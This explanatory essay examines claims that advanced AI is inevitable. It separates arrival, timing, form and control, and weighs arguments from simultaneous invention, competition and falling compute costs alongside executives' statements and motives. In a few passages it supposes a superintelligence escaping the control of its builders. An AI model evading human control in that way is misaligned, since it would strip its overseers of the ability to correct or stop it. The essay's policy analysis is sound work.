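# Claims that advanced AI is inevitable: who makes them, what they do, and whether they are true

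## What does it mean to say that AI is inevitable?

An inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that some development in AI will happen whatever people decide. Most people meet such claims as stock phrases, such as "AI is here to stay", "the genie is out of the bottle" and "if we don't build it, someone else will". *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), describes versions from business, education and defence. Advocates of AI tell companies that they will fall behind without it, and tell teachers that students who cannot use it will struggle to find jobs. In defence, the warning is that China and Russia are already investing in AI weapons. These warnings present adapting and losing out as the only options.

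Lawmakers use the phrases too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software across the world in a moment. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of the pause in AI development that experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." People who fear the technology talk in the same way. In Arab News' *Democracy is in retreat and its adversaries on the rise*, the columnist Eyad Abu Shakra used the genie to describe an AI that escapes human control. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) suggests that for most people AI is something like the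 weather, vast and not something anyone can do much about.

These speakers were not all making the same claim. Dally was talking about existing software that people can copy. Blumenthal was predicting what politicians would do, and Abu Shakra feared that people would lose control of machines. Today's chatbots could be "here to stay" even if nobody ever built a better one. A claim that AI is inevitable can be about whether AI of some kind will exist (arrival), when it will exist (timing), what it will be like and who will own it (form), or whether anyone can govern it (control).

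### Arrival, timing, form and control

A claim that AI will inevitably arrive should specify which kind of AI it means. Chatbots already exist, so the current disputes are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Definitions of AGI also differ. OpenAI's, which Leach quotes, is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while Google's is about mimicking the cognitive abilities of the human brain, so a system could meet one definition without meeting the other.

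AGI is inevitable only if it is possible and somebody would end up building it whatever people chose to do. A technical barrier would make the claim false, and so would a worldwide and permanent refusal to build AGI. Nobody could observe that a refusal was permanent, so a claim that AGI will arrive is very hard to test if it gives no date. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, notes that "can" leads to "will" only if people realise every possible innovation, or at least every economically feasible one, and the many promising technologies that came to nothing count against that. Whether AGI is inevitable matters for deciding whether a permanent ban is worth seeking.

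The claim that AI's timing is inevitable is a separate one, and it is stronger than a forecast. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2030 may turn out right because investors chose to pay for it. Calling the date inevitable adds that other choices about money, chips or law would have led to roughly the same date. A single policy that shifted the date by years would refute that claim. The claim matters for deciding whether to try a pause, which halts some kind of development for a time, or pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two options to the Senate: giving people time to come to grips with the technology, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach observes that Altman took the technology's existence for granted in both cases and left open only when and how it would come out.

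Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, wrote a book called *The Inevitable*, yet he thinks the form a technology takes is largely open. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he compares technology to rain falling in a valley, where nobody can predict the path of a given drop but every drop goes down. He thinks telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. A claim that AI's form is inevitable would be true if competition forced every developer towards the same design and the same sort of owner. It would be false if different forms lasted side by side, as two already do. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Choices about public funding, ownership and design standards depend on how open AI's form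 is. Much of the scholarly argument about AI concerns its form. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor allow that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, but reject the picture of it as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity.

Many people who say the genie is out of the bottle seem to mean that AI cannot be controlled. On this view, once AI of some kind exists, no law, treaty or technical safeguard will limit who has it or what it does. Open-weight models give the claim some support, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A rule that visibly changed behaviour would refute the claim, at least for that behaviour. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which came to look like a fact of life. Then evidence of harm to teenagers began to appear,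 and school districts across the United States started to ban them. Smartphones remained in use, but the rules for them changed. Whether to write rules for AI, and how much to spend on enforcing them, depends on whether AI can be controlled.

A person can accept any of these claims and deny the rest. AGI could be certain to arrive eventually while its date, design, owners and rules remain open. The open-weight models of 2026 may be impossible to recall even if AGI never arrives. Kelly, for example, thinks that prohibiting a technology does not work but that people who adopt it can steer it. Leach finds a contradiction in the hearings, where industry witnesses treated AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might make it stagnate. These claims conflict if both are about whether AI will arrive, but not if the first means that AI will arrive somewhere and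 the second means that the American lead in it is fragile.

### Inevitable, likely, and inevitable unless we act

Many statements that sound like inevitability claims are forecasts with the uncertainty left out. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish "strong" transformationalists, who think it certain that AI will transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge held the strong view. In 1983 he argued that people could be more certain that a "singularity", the point at which technological progress becomes extremely rapid, was coming than of how it would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later pointed out that this would happen only if present trends in technology continued and superintelligence was feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

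The gap between likely and inevitable is wider than a few percentage points. Write A for the event, d for a decision that people might take, and P(A | d) for the probability of A if they take it. A forecast is an average over the decisions that people will probably take:

P(A) = Σ P(d) × P(A | d)

To claim that advanced AI is inevitable is to claim that it will almost certainly be built whichever available option decision-makers choose. Suppose there is a 95% chance that governments do nothing, which makes advanced AI certain, and a 5% chance that they agree on a ban that works, which prevents it. The forecast for advanced AI is then 95%, but the outcome depends entirely on what governments decide. Blumenthal's remark about a pause was a low estimate of the chance that a pause would be chosen, and at the time he chaired a subcommittee with some say in that choice.

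Someone who warns that something is inevitable unless we act puts P(A | d) near 1 for carrying on as now and much lower for some other course. That is a reason to act, whereas "inevitable whatever we do" is a reason to adapt. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, appeared to combine the two claims in a 2026 social media post. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. These statements are consistent if he expects superintelligence to arrive on what he called the "default path" and other paths are available. Whether an outcome is inevitable also depends on who "we" are, because one company or country may be unable to change an outcome that all of them together could change.

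The strong versions draw on an old view called technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Many of its critics work in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Dotson, an STS scholar, takes two forms of determinism from the political scientist Bruce Bimber. In the "nomological" form, technology drives social change in a predictable, law-like way. STS scholars have spent decades compiling detailed histories of innovation as evidence against it. In the "normative" form, technology develops unchecked largely because societies fail to scrutinize it politically and leave innovators and markets to sort the desirable inventions from the undesirable. No decision would help if the nomological form were true, whereas the normative form implies that people could make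 decisions about technology but are not making them.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts texts about AI partly by whether they depict its development as inevitable or leave room for human agency. One much-discussed essay by the head of an AI company does both.

### Amodei's closing passage, sentence by sentence

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable current AI models). He published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The essay is about "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. This is well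 past most definitions of AGI and close to superintelligence. He opens by calling humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", and he explains why near the end.

The explanation begins with the statement that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". The claim about stopping concerns whether the technology will arrive, while the claim about slowing concerns when. The sentences that follow do not support the two claims equally.

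Amodei first argues that powerful AI will arrive. He writes that the formula for it is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right combination of data and computation, and that their creation was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor, or arguably from when they learned to control fire. Because this argument works about as well starting from prehistory as from 1947, when the transistor was invented, it is no guide to whether powerful AI comes in 2027 or 2227, and so it doesn't support the claim about slowing. The word "probably" also moves his statement some way from inevitable towards likely.

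Amodei next argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". This is a modest claim about timing. It concedes that a single company, such as Anthropic, could cause some delay by stopping alone, and it does not cover what would happen if all the companies stopped. On that question, Amodei says that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He has allowed, for the sake of argument, that democracies could govern their own developers, but he argues that powerful AI would arrive regardless, and in a worse form because authoritarian states would own it. He supports this with a motive, the technology's economic and military value, but gives no evidence here about how fast those countries would move on their own.

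He then turns to control between states, writing that there is no meaningful enforcement mechanism and that he does not see how anyone could convince the authoritarian countries to stop. These claims describe the present and what one well-placed observer can foresee. A workable way to check and enforce a halt would answer them, so this part of the argument belongs with "inevitable unless", even though the opening sentence sounds final.

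Amodei also allows an exception. He sees a path to "a slight moderation" in AI development, in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment. This would slow the autocracies by a few years, and the democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully, while a common legal framework handled the race among their own companies. He limits the delay to a few years because the autocracies would eventually build their own chips. On this view, timing can still change by years for the autocracies. Form can change in who builds powerful AI first and how carefully, and control is still undecided within the democracies. If the plan works, it will be because the "raw computation" in his simple formula comes from physical goods that governments can withhold.

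A delay of a few years is not obviously slight. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further out. On the shorter estimate, the delay would be longer than the wait itself. The claim therefore depends heavily on what "substantially" means, and Amodei himself argued for pacing the frontier later in 2026.

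Amodei thinks money stands in the way even of the chip controls. AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and US policymakers have largely rejected the measures that Anthropic proposed. He calls this "the trap", meaning that AI is such a prize that civilization finds it "very difficult" to restrain it at all. This is a weaker claim than saying that restraint is impossible, and the difficulty consists of decisions that people keep making, so his view is close to the normative form of determinism that Bimber describes. The "last few years" that he cites at the start are also evidence about people's decisions. They strongly support the claim that governments have not chosen to slow AI much, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened if governments had.

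The rest of the essay leaves more open than this passage does. Amodei warns that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". He also rejects the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power, saying that its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives for proof. His own case against slowing also rests on incentives, those of companies and states, though there is a far longer record of how states behave than of what motivates machines. In a footnote he adds that giving up whole areas of technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested 25 years earlier, is not the answer. This judgement is about whether people should stop, so it would apply even if stopping were easy.

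## What is the strongest case that advanced AI cannot be stopped?

Amodei stated his case in a few sentences. Other writers have argued the same points at greater length, citing the history of invention, the rewards AI offers and the falling cost of training it.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. In a famous case, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. At least six men claimed to have applied electric power to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, in a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary, they concluded that an invention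 is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

Companies in several countries now have the fast chips, huge collections of text and published training methods needed to build advanced AI. If the founders of one of these companies had gone into another line of work, somebody else would probably have built much the same systems.

The 1922 list is limited because it contains only inventions that somebody made. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists prove that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do, because the examples are not a sample of all ideas. Inventions that people abandoned or never attempted cannot appear on the list, and those cases matter most for whether anyone can stop AI. INSEAD Knowledge recounts that critics also attacked the paper for being imprecise about what counts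 as the same idea.

Studies of fuller populations found much lower rates. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a scientist had about a 2.5% chance of being scooped on any given project. In structural biology, multiple teams independently worked out 2.9% of protein structures. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents. Clancy uses such figures to estimate what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea in a given year is p, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − p)^20. That is 67% when p is 2% and 54% when p is 3%. For important ideas, which attract more people, he tries a p of 10%, which lowers the chance to 12%. He concludes that the main lines of science and technology are robust to the loss of a discoverer, but the smaller offshoots are not.

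Brian Potter's results in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) fit this. He examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 had some kind of multiple effort behind them. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or came close. Potter's sample includes only inventions that worked and changed history, so it has the same gap as the 1922 list. But many people plainly think AI is important, and there is good evidence that one inventor's refusal to work on it would make little difference. Clancy's p applies when other people are free to try, however, and a rule that bound all the rivals would lower it.

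### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's hypothesis also covers inventions nobody has made yet. As EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it, people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) words the condition as efforts not "effectively" ceasing, so a few hobbyists carrying on after everyone else had stopped would not meet it.

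The conjecture is plausible because knowledge accumulates. A ban has to hold every year to prevent something that only has to be invented once. Applying the conjecture to AGI also requires assuming that physics permits a machine with general intelligence. Human brains are some evidence that it does, although philosophers such as John Searle have argued that a machine would lack something that brains have.

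The strength of Bostrom's conjecture depends on which efforts have to continue. If the condition is about science as a whole, the conjecture predicts that a ban on AI alone would eventually fail as long as other research went on. This is a bold prediction, and nobody has observed a ban for long enough to test it. If the condition is about work on the technology in question, the conjecture is close to a truism, because people who keep trying to build something possible will eventually build it. This reading assumes that people keep working on the technology, so it cannot show that they are unable to stop. On either reading, "eventually" could mean ten years or a thousand.

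### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take a much stronger position in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

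Besides simultaneous inventions, the three founders cite similar inventions in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Both nevertheless had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero and bureaucracies that collected taxes. The founders also estimate, from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

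They then discuss technologies that people have held back. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that its advantages would take decades or centuries to arrive, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, though people may be able to delay or regulate it.

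They also expect full automation to outcompete AI that assists workers, even if people would prefer the assistance, because automation can expand without more workers. A better vacuum still needs a person in every room, while a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms by themselves.

*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply, disputes the history. The peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they did not use it for transport, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push carts. This is a fair objection to the claim that societies settle on the one efficient method, though it is weaker evidence about societies in direct competition with each other.

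The First World War and the Cold War provide better evidence on isolation than the Aztecs do. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which largely cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subfields that Americans hardly worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on similar problems. Research by groups that start with the same knowledge can evidently diverge for decades, at least in the details.

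Drago's best example is renewable energy, which governments and investors paid to develop for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. The Mechanize founders could answer that energy falls under the exception they already allow for fields with many substitutes. But fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and they have one now because people decided to pay for it. So whether a technology can be replaced depends partly on earlier choices. This supports Drago's proposal that AI developers build tools that keep human workers competitive.

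He also calls the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology nobody built was not decisive. That is too harsh on the later, narrower rule, which specifies in advance the kind of technology that people will be unable to forgo. But the rule has little support. Its main example is nuclear weapons, which most countries have gone without.

### Economic and military reward

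The rule about overwhelming advantages rests on competition. Vinge added competition to his case for the singularity in a 1993 paper for NASA. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued that superintelligence would benefit its owners so much that people would do anything to build it first. Barnett and colleagues apply the argument to countries. They expect a nation that rejected AI to fall far behind the rest, because a machine could in principle do any task. Amodei's "trap" rests on the same incentive, which even a government that doesn't want AI can feel if it fears that a rival will build it first.

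In a simple model of the argument, two rivals each choose whether to build advanced AI or hold back. Each would rather have AI alone than see both hold back, and would rather both had it than be the only one without. Building is therefore the better choice for each, whatever the other does, so both build even if both would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

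The objection is that the first of those preferences may be wrong. If a government believes that superintelligence could escape the control of whoever builds it, having it alone may be worse than having nobody build it. The government's best choice is then to hold back as long as it is confident that the other side is doing the same. The rivals would still need a way to check on each other, which may be very hard to arrange, but neither would gain by cheating. Penalties for building it could have a similar effect. A large reward is a strong reason to expect people to try to build AI, and restraint would have to overcome it, but the reward does not make building AI inevitable.

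People also disagree about how large the reward is. Fisher and Severini studied the dispute over whether AGI would transform society, and concluded that much of it comes from different views of history rather than different facts about the technology. They found three underlying questions:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology?
- How far back should forecasters look for trends?
- Will innovation keep accelerating?

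For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used much of the forecaster Theodore Modis's data on the growth of complexity in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the long record of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the levelling will take, and nothing about the design of AI models would settle that.

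Forecasters have been wrong both when they assumed growth would continue and when they assumed it would level off. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. One economics study that Fisher and Severini cite found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, which suggests that each new advance takes more effort than the last.

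Fisher and Severini perhaps go too far in suggesting that these questions may never have answers. A working AGI would answer the first, and a long plateau would be strong evidence against the most confident forecasts. But their finding weakens the argument from reward, because the Mechanize rule applies only to quick and overwhelming advantages. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly and run into bottlenecks has no reason to think the rule applies to it.

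### Falling cost

The last argument is about what happens after governments impose a limit. They could limit compute, the computing power used to train a model, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run that needs C FLOP today will need C / g^t after t years. For a run that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement falls as follows:

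| Years from now | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The threefold column is close to their central estimate, and the sixfold column is a little above their range. The rate could have changed since 2023.

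A fixed limit on compute therefore gets weaker every year. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a dangerous system would need 10^27 today. This hundredfold margin runs out after log 100 / log g years, which is about 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Governments could keep the margin by lowering the limit each year, but they would have to watch more and more computers. A single chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 10^22 in a year. A run that needs 10^26 today would need only that many in a little over eight years at the threefold rate, or about five at the sixfold rate. Cheaper chips would also let more people afford a run of any given size.

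The calculation's weak point is that it treats g as a constant. Efficiency improves because researchers work on it and run experiments, many of which need a lot of compute. A treaty that restricted this research as well as the largest training runs would probably slow the improvement. The estimates also describe how quickly the compute needed to match a performance level falls after some model has reached it. Under a ban, nobody would have built the dangerous system for others to imitate. The trend also can't continue forever, because any given capability must need some minimum amount of compute, though nobody knows how much.

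### Which senses the arguments support

Simultaneous invention suggests that advanced AI will arrive if people remain free to work on it, and that no single company could prevent this. The completion conjecture also concerns whether advanced AI will arrive, not when. Barnett and colleagues argue that it will arrive and that it will take the form of full automation, which they expect to beat tools that assist workers. They leave the timing open, conceding that delay may be possible. Economic and military rewards are another reason to expect advanced AI to arrive, and to expect control to be difficult when rivals cannot check on each other.

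Falling cost is mainly relevant to control. It is strong evidence that a fixed limit will eventually fail, but much weaker evidence against a limit that governments keep lowering. None of the arguments supports the claim that the timing is inevitable. Falling cost even implies that the timing can be changed, because we can use it to estimate how many years a limit would delay advanced AI.

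## Which executives and investors call AI unstoppable, and what does the claim do for them?

The founders of Mechanize argue at length that advanced AI is inevitable, but other people who run and finance AI companies usually state it in a sentence or take it for granted. Several of the best-known statements are more limited than they seem.

### What they have claimed

In a short essay called "The Intelligence Age", published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" and added that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there" (quoted in Parekh, *AI*). His forecast leaves the timing open, but three thousand days from then would be December 2032. Altman also wrote that "compute, energy, and human will" pave the path to the new age, so he counted people's willingness to build it as one of the requirements.

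Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came closer to a true inevitability claim. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026 that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Two weeks later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He treats its arrival and timing as settled but its form as undecided. He does not think AI must automate work faster than it makes people more capable, whereas the Mechanize founders expect full automation to prevail. He also lists keeping humanity in control as a problem to work on, which implies that control is possible.

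In his most widely quoted remark, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, recommended speed and did not claim that AI was inevitable. In September 2026, days after Amodei and others had called for slower development, CBS News asked him whether AI progress should slow down and how that might affect American competition with China. The Free Press Journal reports his answer: "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." His recommendation assumes that companies can choose their speed. Huang would apparently hurry even if China stopped, unlike people who say that the United States must hurry because China will.

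In the same interview, Huang said that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that this is a different policy from going as fast as possible, and that Huang had earlier advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. In both remarks, Huang treats the timing of AI as something people decide.

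Investors have made similar statements. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends and keeps spiralling upward. But he also wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, a warning that makes sense only if somebody could slow it. In June 2024, Masayoshi Son told shareholders of his company, SoftBank, that AI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive within ten years. He intended to help fund it, and SoftBank later became one of OpenAI's largest investors.

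Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, made the claim about his own work. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The evidence on simultaneous invention gives some support to the idea that the technology would have arrived without him, as long as only one scientist stays out of the field.

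### Two chief executives' essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared Altman's essay with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared a few weeks later in October 2024. Barkett treats both as attempts to create a "sociotechnical imaginary", the STS term for a widely shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring. Altman's essay is short and declarative, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett read both closely for what the writers included, left out and took for granted, and then looked for features that the two had in common despite the difference in style. There were four:

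- **Self-exemption.** The writer criticises grand prophecies and then makes one. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness.
- **Teleological naturalization.** The writer presents the result of particular decisions as the next step in history. Altman runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and he reduces years of disputed research choices and heavy spending to three words, "deep learning worked".
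- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a risk but does not let it affect the conclusion. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then says he has no fear that people will run out of things to do and remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer makes his company seem necessary without describing it as a business. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and neither man mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors.

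Naturalization is the move that bears most directly on inevitability, and Barkett has better evidence of it for Altman than for Amodei. In the main quotation from Amodei, he writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get it there sooner. That claim explicitly stops short of inevitability, and it concerns the direction of societies, not whether anyone could stop AI. Amodei's case that stopping is untenable came later, in January 2026.

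Barkett acknowledges that this method does not measure how audiences respond. Barkett also claims that running a frontier developer pushes people towards this way of writing whatever their personal views. Competitors have good reasons to sound different, so Barkett treats the likeness between their essays as evidence of that pressure. But two essays are little evidence for this, and Barkett grants that imitation or shared market pressures could explain part of the likeness.

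Barkett suggests extending the comparison to other companies, including Meta. Zuckerberg's August essay would be a mixed case. PPC Land, a site for the advertising trade, found that the essay's 6,542 words do not include "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram", although Meta's advertising revenue of $59.36 billion a quarter pays for the computing he describes. This omission resembles implicit indispensability. But Zuckerberg also says openly that Meta is indispensable. He names the company freely, contrasts it with "most other labs" and tells readers that the future will be better if Meta's principles lead.

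### What the claim can do for the people who make it

Investors have more reason to fund an expensive, unfinished technology if they think it is certain to arrive. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, reads Altman's essay partly as a message to investors. Daly, on a personal blog, is harsher about Zuckerberg, comparing superintelligence to a timeshare that is always nearly built and whose sellers need the money today. In Daly's view, Meta can count any feature it releases as progress and put off anything its models cannot do until a later version, so the claim can never be proved wrong.

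Meta's spending fits this account. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". Meta then raised the low end of its spending forecast for the year at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. Shareholders who believed him would have tolerated the increases more easily, but Meta would also have raised the forecast if it had found more uses for computing power. To attract capital, an executive also has to persuade investors that his own company will be among the winners, because they can be ruined by backing the wrong company even if the technology is certain to arrive.

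The claim may also help companies recruit. Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence division in a memo in June 2025, during what Fortune (2025) called an extraordinary hiring spree. Researchers who expect superintelligence soon may want to work where it is developed, and two start-ups that competed for them, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, had already made advanced AI their central mission. That August, Fortune (2025) observed that Meta's mission was still to improve the products that keep people on its social networks. The grander goal of superintelligence could have made Meta more attractive to researchers, but so could its salaries and computers, and the hiring alone does not show which mattered.

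Many of the people AI companies have recruited do not accept that the pace is fixed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to create a framework for slowing AI development, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Signers included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

Hinton's remark is the best evidence that the claim can excuse a speaker, because he called it an excuse himself. The same excuse answers Zuckerberg, who wrote in August that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. A developer who thinks AI is coming regardless can reply that staying out would change only who builds it. Altman's "deep learning worked" has a similar but subtler effect, because it describes an event without mentioning anyone who caused it and so leaves nobody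 to hold responsible.

The claim that AI is inevitable is also a convenient argument against regulation. If the technology will arrive anyway, a law looks pointless, or even harmful if it only lets somebody worse build the technology first. Zuckerberg argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads towards centralised power, and that governments should be especially wary of such restrictions if other nations restrict less. The Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, finds that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. The proposals include faster construction of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

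Meta has also set up four political action committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to the column. This is strong evidence that Meta wants to prevent regulation, and it suggests that Meta expects the laws to have some effect, since it would have little reason to fight laws that changed nothing. A company that believes state laws matter can consistently believe that superintelligence is certain, but it cannot honestly tell lawmakers that their efforts are futile.

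The evidence is weakest for the idea that the claim pushes customers to adopt AI. The warnings about falling behind that Eisikovits described are plainly meant to do this, and Zuckerberg offers a friendlier version of them. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, so everyone should have one. This implies that anyone without one will lose. But a sales argument is not evidence that anybody bought or used AI because of it. A firm may adopt AI because its managers fear being left behind, or because the software saves money. To separate these motives, researchers would have to compare buyers who had heard the claim with similar buyers who had not.

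Surveys of public mood also don't settle whether the claim persuades people. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Washington Examiner, more than half of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That is little sign of successful persuasion, but people may still adopt a technology they dislike if they think they have no choice.

### Perhaps they simply believe it

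Executives and investors can use the claim in all of these ways and still believe it. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, who has followed Altman's writing for about ten years, thinks Altman generally writes what he is very confident will come true and does not try to overhype. That is only one observer's impression, and Altman's statements from before he had much to sell are better evidence. According to the Platformer column, he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. He evidently took the idea seriously long before ChatGPT made it profitable, although a person can think superintelligence possible and dangerous without thinking it inevitable.

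The companies' spending is also some evidence that their executives believe the claim, because they would be taking an enormous risk with their own businesses if they privately expected AI to stall. They have expressed much more confidence than many researchers have. Daly cites a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved greatly since then, and some of those researchers may have changed their minds. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that the executives were only repeating an expert consensus.

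Barkett accepts the sceptical view that talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation up while talk of curing disease keeps regulators friendly, but thinks it is incomplete. In Barkett's account, a chief executive who writes about the future of civilization also comes to see himself as its steward, which changes what he thinks his own interests are. Barkett therefore denies that Amodei's self-exemption is evidence of bad faith.

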